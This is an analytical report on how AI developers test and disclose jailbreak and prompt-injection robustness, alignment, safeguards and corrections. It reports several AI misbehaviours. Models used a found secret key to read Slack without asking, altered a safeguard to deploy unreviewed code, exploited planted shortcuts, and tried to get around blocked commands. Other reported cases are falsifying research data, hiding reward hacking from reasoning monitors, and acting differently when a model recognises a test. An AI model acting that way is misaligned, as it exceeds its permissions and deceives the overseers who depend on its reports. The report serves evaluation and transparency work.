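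OpenAI's second test uses attackers that read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those it used in training.

OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks in the complete system. One part of that search used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the model under attack. The automated attackers had an advantage over outsiders because they had access to Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. The search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

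Computing hours measure effort, not skill, so they don't answer Kaur's question of whether the same attackers would have broken an unsafe model. The fixed set of prompts meets that test because the same prompts succeeded so often against Sol. A reader would want a similar figure for the four companies, such as how many serious jailbreaks they found in an earlier model with the same time and access.

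### What 99.79% means for a persistent attacker

For the office agent, prompt injection through web pages and files is the greater danger. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If a model resists each attempt with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, then:

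chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − *sⁿ*

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol (*s* = 0.9623) | GPT-6 Astra (*s* = 0.9979) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 88% |

An attacker would have an even chance of success after about 18 attempts on Sol and about 330 on Astra. This improvement makes attacks slower and easier to notice. But posting a thousand pages with hidden instructions costs very little, and on these assumptions at least one would probably work.

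Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that a test contains 10,000 different attacks, of which 21 always work and the rest never do. The model's score is 99.79%. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 0.21% chance of success, because every repeat gives the same result. An attacker who tries 100 different attacks has about a 19% chance, and one who has learned from someone else which attacks work will succeed the first time.

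All three attackers face a model with the same published score. When attacks vary in strength and the attacker repeats one, the formula overstates the danger. When the attacker learns from failures, or attackers share what works, the formula can greatly understate it. The developer may also adapt, by noticing a burst of attempts, closing the account and training the next version to resist. A per-attempt rate is therefore most useful alongside results for attackers limited to a stated number of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, and the developer should say whether each attempt was a repeat, a variation or a new attack.

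### Gray Swan's tests

Gray Swan, an outside company, supplied a test of that kind. The test used 1,810 attacks from competitions Gray Swan had run earlier in 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer control, and measured how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, the estimated rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

These results are worse than OpenAI's own. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's 0.21% success rate per attempt would give attackers a 3.1% chance of succeeding within 15 tries, and Gray Swan's figure is nearly three times as high. The improvement over Sol is also smaller, about threefold compared with 18-fold in the internal test. This is probably partly because the internal test uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra to resist attacks. But the scenarios differ too, and Gray Swan chose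 its attacks from a collection, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from training against GPT-Red. For a company choosing an agent, Gray Swan's result is still the better guide to how the agent will handle unfamiliar attackers.

Suppose the office agent had produced these results. Its developer promised that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks would send a file to a stranger. The agent would meet that promise if an "attack" means a single attempt, where the rate is 0.21%, but not if it means a campaign of up to 15 attempts, where the rate is 8.5%. The developer has to define "attack" before testing, or it can choose whichever meaning gives the better result.

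Comparing results across companies is harder still. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Readers can't rank the model against Astra unless both companies used the same attacks, safeguards and number of attempts. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards and found that differences in settings can make scores hard to compare even when two companies report the same benchmark.

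### Replaying real work

Alignment tests examine how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, whereas robustness tests examine what an attacker can make it do. The largest alignment test in the Astra card is a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools they called, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's files. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

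Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at level 4. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

The counts are small, but if the flags were independent, a standard approximation puts the true reduction between about 30% and 70%, so Astra's advantage is unlikely to be chance. It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed, because OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and Astra's contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra might have behaved no better than Sol. OpenAI could reduce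 this uncertainty by having people grade a random sample of both models' actions without seeing the models' reasoning.

The tasks also limit what the result can show, because they are the everyday work of one company's engineers. OpenAI considers the simulation more useful for predicting behaviour inside the company than outside it. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Mowshowitz rejects any attempt to draw conclusions about alignment from counts on mundane tasks, a practice he had previously criticised at Anthropic. His objection is strongest for rare, high-stakes situations, which seldom arise in routine coding. A company can still learn a good deal from the counts about how often a coding agent oversteps its permissions on a normal day.

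OpenAI also gave Sol and Astra extremely difficult cybersecurity exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut, known as a honeypot, in the surrounding software. Sol made a substantial attempt to use it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Yet when the UK AI Security Institute ran other simulated exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules were more explicit. Astra's honeypot result was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in a similar situation.

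### What a model's internal activity adds

Anthropic's alignment assessments combine behavioural tests with analysis of the model's internal activity. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's behaviour was roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that it was doing something it should not.

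When an agent deletes the wrong folder, its behaviour alone cannot show whether it misunderstood the request or recognised that the deletion was forbidden and went ahead. Clearer instructions could fix a misunderstanding but might do little to stop an agent from knowingly breaking a rule.

One common way to look for such awareness starts with the list of numbers *x* that the model holds for each token. Researchers compare the lists from texts that involve, say, rule-breaking with those from similar texts that do not, and find a direction *v* along which the two groups differ. If *v* has length 1, then:

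signal = *v* · *x*

*x* with the signal removed = *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*

The first line measures how strongly the concept is present, whatever the model writes. The second lets researchers suppress the concept and rerun the model to see whether its behaviour changes.

*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that these methods regularly revealed signals of rule violation, concealment and manipulation during forbidden actions, even when a monitor reading only the chain of thought would have missed them.

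A model might represent "this breaks a rule" because it is about to break the rule or because it is checking that it won't, so the signal is most informative when it accompanies a forbidden action. The direction *v* also depends on the examples that researchers chose, and it may capture something related, such as danger in general. A developer that cites this evidence should report how often the signal appears during harmless work, because readers need that rate to judge what the signal means during a harmful action.

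### When the model recognises a test

Both the simulation and Anthropic's assessment rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When a judge model was shown a real and a simulated version and asked which was real, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant that it could not tell them apart.

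A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of tasks that the model recognises as tests, and suppose that it behaves perfectly in those. Then:

true rate of misbehaviour = observed rate ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 9.6%, Astra's rate of serious flags rises only from 0.063% to 0.070%. If Sol recognised no tests, Astra would have to have recognised 53% of its tasks as tests, mostly without mentioning it, for its rate to match Sol's 0.135%. OpenAI made a similar check by removing every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The awareness Astra expressed therefore can't explain its advantage, though unspoken awareness might.

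Other tests are harder to interpret because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

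The honeypot test has drawn the same criticism. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the setting contrived and points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs. OpenAI says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built, but attacked it anyway. Recognising a test evidently does not guarantee good behaviour, but this gives little reassurance about Astra, which may respond differently to the same suspicion.

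Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have broken rules because it thought no one could be harmed. The institute was still investigating this. Such behaviour is still dangerous if a model can mistake a real environment for a test. The institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

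Examining a model's internal activity helps most with detecting unspoken awareness of being tested. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic looks for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, suppresses them and checks whether behaviour changes. Suppressing them in Mythos Preview increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models, so ordinary test results had probably made the model look somewhat more honest than it was. The suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model's thinking, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

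Newer models still show evaluation awareness, meaning they sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic calls the rates of this awareness significant and says that the model does not always verbalise it. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models. Developers should therefore publish the rates of verbalised and unverbalised awareness for each alignment test, along with the results when they suppress the internal signals of that awareness.

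### Sentences that the results support

These tests justify only claims that specify the model, the test and the rate. The table compares some of these claims with shorter ones that go beyond the evidence.

| Evidence | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's injection test | "Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts by our automated attacker." | "Astra is robust to prompt injection." |
| Gray Swan's test | "With safeguards on, 15 attempts at attacks from this set succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time." | "Attackers have an 8.5% chance of success." |
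| OpenAI's simulation | "On 54,218 replayed coding tasks, our monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol." | "Astra is aligned." |
| OpenAI's honeypot test | "Astra did not use the planted shortcut in these exercises." | "Astra stays within its permitted scope." |

The word "robust" on its own does not specify the attacker, the number of attempts or the safeguards. Calling a model "aligned" is a claim about what it is disposed to do in all kinds of situations, including those in which it believes nobody is watching. A test in which the model may suspect it is being watched cannot settle that claim.

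Comparisons between models are easier to defend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", and both the fixed and the adaptive tests support this for the attacks OpenAI tried. It also calls Astra "better aligned" than Sol. The simulation, the workplace tests and the honeypot all support that claim, but the doubts about awareness and missed behaviour apply to each of them.

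OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "our most aligned model" and cites the honeypot test as one example of the evidence. The page reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the system card reports 55.4% and, for a slightly updated version of the test, 59.6%. Astra's rate was zero each time, so it still did better than Sol, but a reader who wants to repeat the test needs to know which version produced which number.

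The office agent's developer could write that, with all filters on, its agent leaked no files on 300 English web pages containing attacks, that an attacker not used in training wrote half of the attacks, and that each attack had up to 15 attempts. It could add how often the agent appeared to recognise the test. A customer could use this information to decide whether to let the agent read pages written by strangers.

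## Explaining training choices, safeguards and later changes

A test result applies to a product as it was on the day of the test. To judge whether the result will still hold next month, a customer of the office agent also needs to know why the developer designed it that way and what might lead the developer to change it.

Suppose the developer lists "restricted file sharing" among the agent's features. A customer learns little more than that some restriction exists. Now suppose the developer adds that the agent used to ask users to approve each new address, but users in a trial approved nearly every request without reading it. The developer therefore switched to a fixed list of approved addresses, which blocks about 1 in 50 legitimate deliveries. The customer now knows which failure the list is meant to prevent and what the developer gave up to prevent it. Knowing about the blocked deliveries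 is useful because users annoyed by them may later push the developer to loosen the list.

Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI each published an account of this kind in autumn 2026, with different gaps.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task, for example by altering the checks that a program has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers often penalise it. In one training run for Gemini, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning.

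Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the analysis of this run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

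Someone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model was cheating less. A rough calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that the number grew by the same 26% as the signs of hacking:

unmentioned shortcuts: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 at the start, 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46 at the end

mentioned shortcuts: 100 − 11 = 89 at the start, 126 − 46 = 80 at the end

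On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop is much larger because it is a drop in suspicious words, and a model can use far fewer of them while still mentioning most of its shortcuts.

Google also examined a comparable run done after it hid the reasoning from the grader. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

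A developer that keeps all such penalties away from a model's reasoning gives up some possible gains, a loss that *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, calls a "monitorability tax". The paper found that mild pressure on the reasoning could make models more capable and better behaved, while strong pressure taught them to hide their intentions. Google's figures help explain why a company might accept the loss.

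The passage Cheng quotes gives percentages without the number of shortcuts they are based on, so readers can't tell how precise they are. A mistake in a small experimental run is also easier to admit than one in a product.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted a related mistake in training models they released. Graders, which are models that score another model's work during training, could see that model's written reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, this affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for three Claude models. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It argued that the mistake did little harm, because seeing the reasoning barely changed the grader's scores and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

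Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But it described how both checks could have missed serious damage. If a model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the aim while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. How likely this is depends on how much reinforcement learning the model went through, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. Redwood concluded that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

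### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot AI had a strong reason to change its model instead of relying on filters. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall it or make them run safeguards around it. In tests published by NIST, British and American government institutes found that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

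Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3's October 2026 successor as the same model with much more post-training. According to the company's disclosures, as summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the mid-training data, which a model sees between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

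The company then compared versions on its own test of how well they exploit recently disclosed flaws, with three attempts at each task. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard, and this one shows that the effect was modest. Post-training without the removal added 57.2 points to Kimi K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Moonshot could have truthfully reported that it had doubled the share of attacks that fail, from 9.5% to 19.0%, which would have made the safeguard look much more effective.

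Moonshot gave two reasons for accepting a score of 81%. First, it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it maintained that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Second, it argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The first reason implies that the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever closed models improve. A customer or government that knows this can expect the next Kimi model to be more dangerous, even if Moonshot's policy stays the same.

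The claim about closed models rests on Moonshot's own test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 is a closed model that dates from June, more than three months before K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's claim could still be true of other closed models.

Maier notes that the announcement gives no information on training data or compute, so readers cannot tell how much material Moonshot removed. They would need both versions' scores on ordinary programming to judge how much the removal harms legitimate users. They would also need to know how easily further training restores the lost ability, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do that training.

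### OpenAI's safeguards for its own staff

A company's staff often use a model before the public does, and they may give it access to valuable code and computers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra even for use inside the company, because of the model's ability to hack and to act on its own. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it tightened its controls on training and testing after a security incident involving Hugging Face, and again once it saw that the model might reach the "Critical" level.

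OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and restricted access to them. It extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools. It also introduced "blocking" alignment tests, which Astra had to pass before internal use. Staff could widely use the model as a coding agent only after an initial period of restricted use. Work that did not meet the new rules had to stop until it complied.

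The pauses show that OpenAI applied the rules to its own projects even when this slowed them down. They also suggest that some work with Astra-class models had started before the rules existed. OpenAI also disclosed the "significant compute cost" of extending monitoring to Astra's work for outside customers.

Two months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use began. The blocking tests appear to do this for Astra.

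It is harder to judge how demanding the tests were. In its account of internal deployment, OpenAI gives no pass mark and does not say whether any version of Astra failed. It also omits how long the restricted period lasted, how much work was paused and who could grant exceptions. Who could grant exceptions matters because the Future of Life Institute had also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety group. If OpenAI had reported, for example, that two early versions failed and that staff waited three weeks, readers would have known that the tests could delay a launch.

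### What a useful account of safeguards contains

Developers increasingly combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead directly to harm. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth and describes safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. The safeguards chapter of Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has a similar structure. It covers training, measures that act while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, access for trusted users, and AI control, meaning measures that limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

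Naming the layers gives readers a structure to fill in. For each layer, they need to know what it should stop, which users and products it covers, how often it makes mistakes and where its developer knows it to be weak. For the office agent, the account might look like this, with invented figures:

| Layer | What it should stop | Coverage | Measured errors | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to ignore hidden instructions | Attacks in web pages and files | Every product that uses the model | Model follows 2 attacks in 1,000 | Developer tested only English pages |
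| List of approved addresses | Files going to strangers | Public version only | Blocks 1 in 50 legitimate deliveries | No control over what approved recipients do |
| Monitor | Planned leaks | Jobs that use tools | Misses 1 in 10 planted leaks and stops 1 in 200 honest jobs | Weaker when the model writes little reasoning |
| Review of accounts | Repeated abuse by one customer | Paying customers | Not measured | Acts only after the abuse |

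These entries describe the size and kind of each weakness without explaining how to exploit it. "Not measured" is also useful, because it keeps readers from relying on that layer.

Safeguards can vary between users of the same product. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different answers, and a safety score for one group does not apply to the other.

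A filter has two error rates, and readers need both, along with an estimate of how common forbidden requests are. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are forbidden, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones:

forbidden requests blocked = 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless requests blocked = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

If 100 in every million requests are forbidden, a filter that blocks 95% of forbidden requests and 1% of harmless ones will produce a set of blocked requests that is more than 99% harmless. A looser filter might block 80% of forbidden requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. For every million requests, it would block about 9,000 fewer harmless ones and let through 15 more forbidden ones. That could be a sensible trade for mild insults and a terrible one for biological weapons, so a developer should publish the reason for its choice alongside the rates.

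The protection also depends on what the model does after a safeguard blocks it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review feature, in which a second model blocks commands it classifies as unsafe. In tests that began just after such a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command, while Astra never did. A developer that replaces the model therefore needs to test its safeguards again, even if they haven't changed.

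Developers could add an entry comparing results with a layer switched on and off. Moonshot reported this comparison, and Maier proposes that other developers do the same. For the office agent, comparing leaks with and without the monitor would show how much protection the monitor adds beyond the approved list.

### When old claims go stale

OpenAI updated the Astra card on three days in the month after its release. On 9 September, it clarified the limits of its alignment tests. On 22 September, it corrected health scores, added an appendix on two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted that it had revised some alignment tests. On 29 September, it added an appendix on dots, its always-on agents.

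A new model can make old test results misleading even when it keeps the old model's name and structure. In government tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Anyone relying on that result for "Kimi" in November would have badly underestimated K3.1 Pro, which started from the same model.

Adding or changing a filter affects only results measured with safeguards on, such as Gray Swan's 8.5% for prompt injection. Astra's jailbreak scores were measured without safeguards, so they still apply to the model.

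New products can expose a model to conditions that earlier tests did not cover. Dots, for example, run on Astra, but Astra's results on short, separate tasks are weak evidence about the safety of an agent that works continuously.

Developers may also need to revise old claims about a product that has not changed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, which nobody knew at launch because the test for this did not exist yet.

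### What a good correction looks like

OpenAI was right to date its correction of the health scores, list it at the top of the card, repeat the notice beside the affected table and give the cause as a misconfiguration. But the notices omit the earlier scores and don't explain what the misconfiguration was. Astra now leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on the test designed for health professionals. Readers can't tell from the card alone whether the error had made that lead look larger or smaller, or whether it could have affected other tests.

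When OpenAI clarified the alignment tests, it added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and it identified tests it had built after training ended. The card's opening summary now refers to these limits right after the claim that Astra is "better aligned". OpenAI's separate safety overview, dated 3 September, makes the same claim without that reference. A correction needs to appear on every page that repeats the claim, because many readers see only the shortest one.

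To reduce confusion, OpenAI also removed a chart from its section on how Astra reasons about being graded. Anyone who cited the chart can no longer point to it. Keeping it with a label explaining the problem would have been clearer. OpenAI handled the revised alignment tests better, by keeping the original results in the main text and putting Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

If a mistake could happen again, the correction should also explain how the developer will catch it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic found one error that had exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to its training signal. A separate error affected three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found its own earlier cases with a system it built to scan automatically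 for this kind of mistake.

Suppose the office agent's developer discovers that it ran its 300 attack tests with a stricter monitor setting than customers get. When it repeats the tests on the normal setting, 4 of the 300 attacks leak a file. A good correction would give both results and the date, explain the wrong setting, and withdraw the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks succeed. It would also tell customers who relied on that claim, keep the old report available with a warning, and describe the automatic check that now compares the test settings with those of the product.

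## Deciding what the public, customers and regulators each see

The office agent's developer can safely publish how often its monitor misses a planted leak. Publishing the monitor's exact instructions would let attackers practise getting round them, but the developer could show them to a regulator with little risk. Developers therefore have to decide who sees each detail as well as which details to disclose.

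### Why OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture secret

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and number of layers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 only as a "Transformer-style model" trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models.

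The competitive reason is strongest for the dataset and the training method. A rival that knew both could have copied the results without paying for the failed experiments behind them. The model's size and training compute would have helped rivals estimate OpenAI's costs, but the number of blocks would have helped them much less.

Commercial secrets also lose value with age. Few competitors would want to copy a 2023 model today, yet OpenAI still hasn't published GPT-4's depth. Readers need that figure to make sense of Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Publishing it would reveal an upper limit on Astra's depth, but probably little else that a rival could use.

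OpenAI did not explain how disclosing the missing details could cause harm. They might help other groups build equally capable models sooner and with less care, which is a reason to protect training methods but hardly a reason to hide the number of blocks. They might also help people attack GPT-4 itself. Someone who can only send text to a model gains little from knowing how many blocks it has, but can gain a lot from knowing its safeguards. For example, the automated attackers that OpenAI used on Astra benefited from reading its internal safeguard policies. Information about where a company stores its weights, and who can reach them, could also help someone steal them.

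The safety reason for withholding details therefore applies best to filters, monitors and physical security, none of which OpenAI listed among its omissions. Competition is a better explanation for withholding most of the architecture.

The GPT-4 report also contains a useful example of partial disclosure. OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs, using the formula:

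*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

*C* is the training compute, *c* is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the company used, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the smaller runs. OpenAI published the curve with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers could see that the prediction had worked without learning how much compute the model took. Redwood Research's idea of stating a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth works the same way.

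Outsiders guessed at the missing facts anyway. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated that a conventional model of the size people imagined for GPT-4 would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. Partly for that reason, it speculated that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts. Competitors with their own large models can make and test such guesses far better than customers can, so such secrecy probably hides more from the public than from rivals.

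OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness. A company that can do this has an option between full publication and secrecy.

### What open-weight models have already revealed

DeepSeek has published its models' block counts, expert counts, attention design and training schedule, so critics of secrecy can reasonably ask what a closed company protects by hiding the same kinds of facts.

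This objection works well against the safety reason. If knowing a model's number of experts were dangerous, the danger would already exist, and one more company's number would add little. The objection works less well against the commercial reason. Competitors can already find many possible designs in published models, but they don't know which ones work best at a scale that few companies can afford. DeepSeek also benefits from publishing because people need to know a model's structure to run it. A company that sells access to a closed model doesn't get that benefit.

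Reports on open-weight models don't set a precedent for publishing filter settings either, because people who download a model run it without the developer's filters.

### The cost to small developers

Another objection is that disclosure burdens start-ups more than large companies. Perault makes this argument in *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. Laws that punish inaccurate disclosures force companies to check every statement carefully. A large company can give this work to its lawyers and policy staff, but a start-up may have neither and would have to take people off its product. Different rules in each US state would multiply the work. Perault expects this to leave fewer, larger companies in the market.

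Perault instead proposes a short fact sheet listing the model's release date, training data cutoff and supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to its terms of service, and perhaps the model's scores on well-established benchmarks. Only the developer of the base model would have to publish one, since a start-up that adapts someone else's model may not know how it was trained.

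The argument that disclosure takes too much work is weaker for architecture than for testing. The office agent's developer already knows the agent's context length and how long it keeps notes, and could write both down in minutes. Running 300 attack tests and checking the results takes much longer. But a customer could read all of Perault's fact sheet and still not know whether the agent leaks files, so a developer that skips the tests passes the risk of leaks on to its customers.

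Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European Union's code of practice lets smaller companies write less detailed reports.

Perault also argues that forcing AI developers to predict future harms would be unconstitutional. US courts allow the government to compel commercial disclosures mainly when they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He says the rule would fail for the same reasons as two California requirements that a federal appeals court blocked: that companies assess risks to children (*NetChoice v. Bonta*) and that social media companies report on their moderation policies (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). According to him, *NetChoice* applies even to reports that only the government sees, so a confidential filing would not avoid the problem.

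If he is right, the law could more easily compel the least useful disclosures. The number of blocks in a model is purely factual, while a safety case, which would be far more useful to a customer, consists largely of judgements about risk. Measured results, such as the number of attacks that succeeded in a stated test, are probably the best compromise, because they are factual and bear directly on safety.

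### Matching details to decisions

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, published draft recommendations in 2026 on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains the thinking behind them. Wallace works for the organisation, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

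Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by the report's main readers. What counts as material therefore depends on the reader. Benchmark scores, for example, may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, in standard formats and with the same methods each year, so that readers can compare reports.

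For the office agent, materiality gives quite different lists:

- An office manager deciding whether the agent may open web pages by strangers needs the leak rate with filters on, the number of attempts each attacker had, and the share of legitimate deliveries that the agent blocks.
- A worker deciding whether to give it personal files needs to know what it saves, for how long, and how to delete it.
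- An investor needs to know who on the board is responsible for the risk of a leak and what one might cost the company.
- A regulator deciding whether to demand changes needs the test logs, the monitor's instructions and enough of the architecture to judge whether the monitor can work.

The weakness of sorting readers this way is that the developer decides who they are and what they need. People outside the intended audience often find the problems. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the scores of human experts, which the company might have thought few readers would want. Reed and colleagues had to add them to show how well the model had done. Materiality is therefore more useful for deciding what to put on the first page than what to keep secret. Developers should publish details by default and restrict one only when they can name the harm that publishing it would cause.

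### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides information among the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, firms that build products on a model, and the public. Companies can comply by following a code of practice or in other ways.

The *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to the code, shows how finely the rules divide the facts about a model.

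| Detail | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture, about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them, about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier models it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
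| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

Developers must give firms their share of this information without waiting for a request, but they have to give the AI Office information only when it asks, either for itself or for a national authority. The Office must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, ask only for what it strictly needs, and protect trade secrets.

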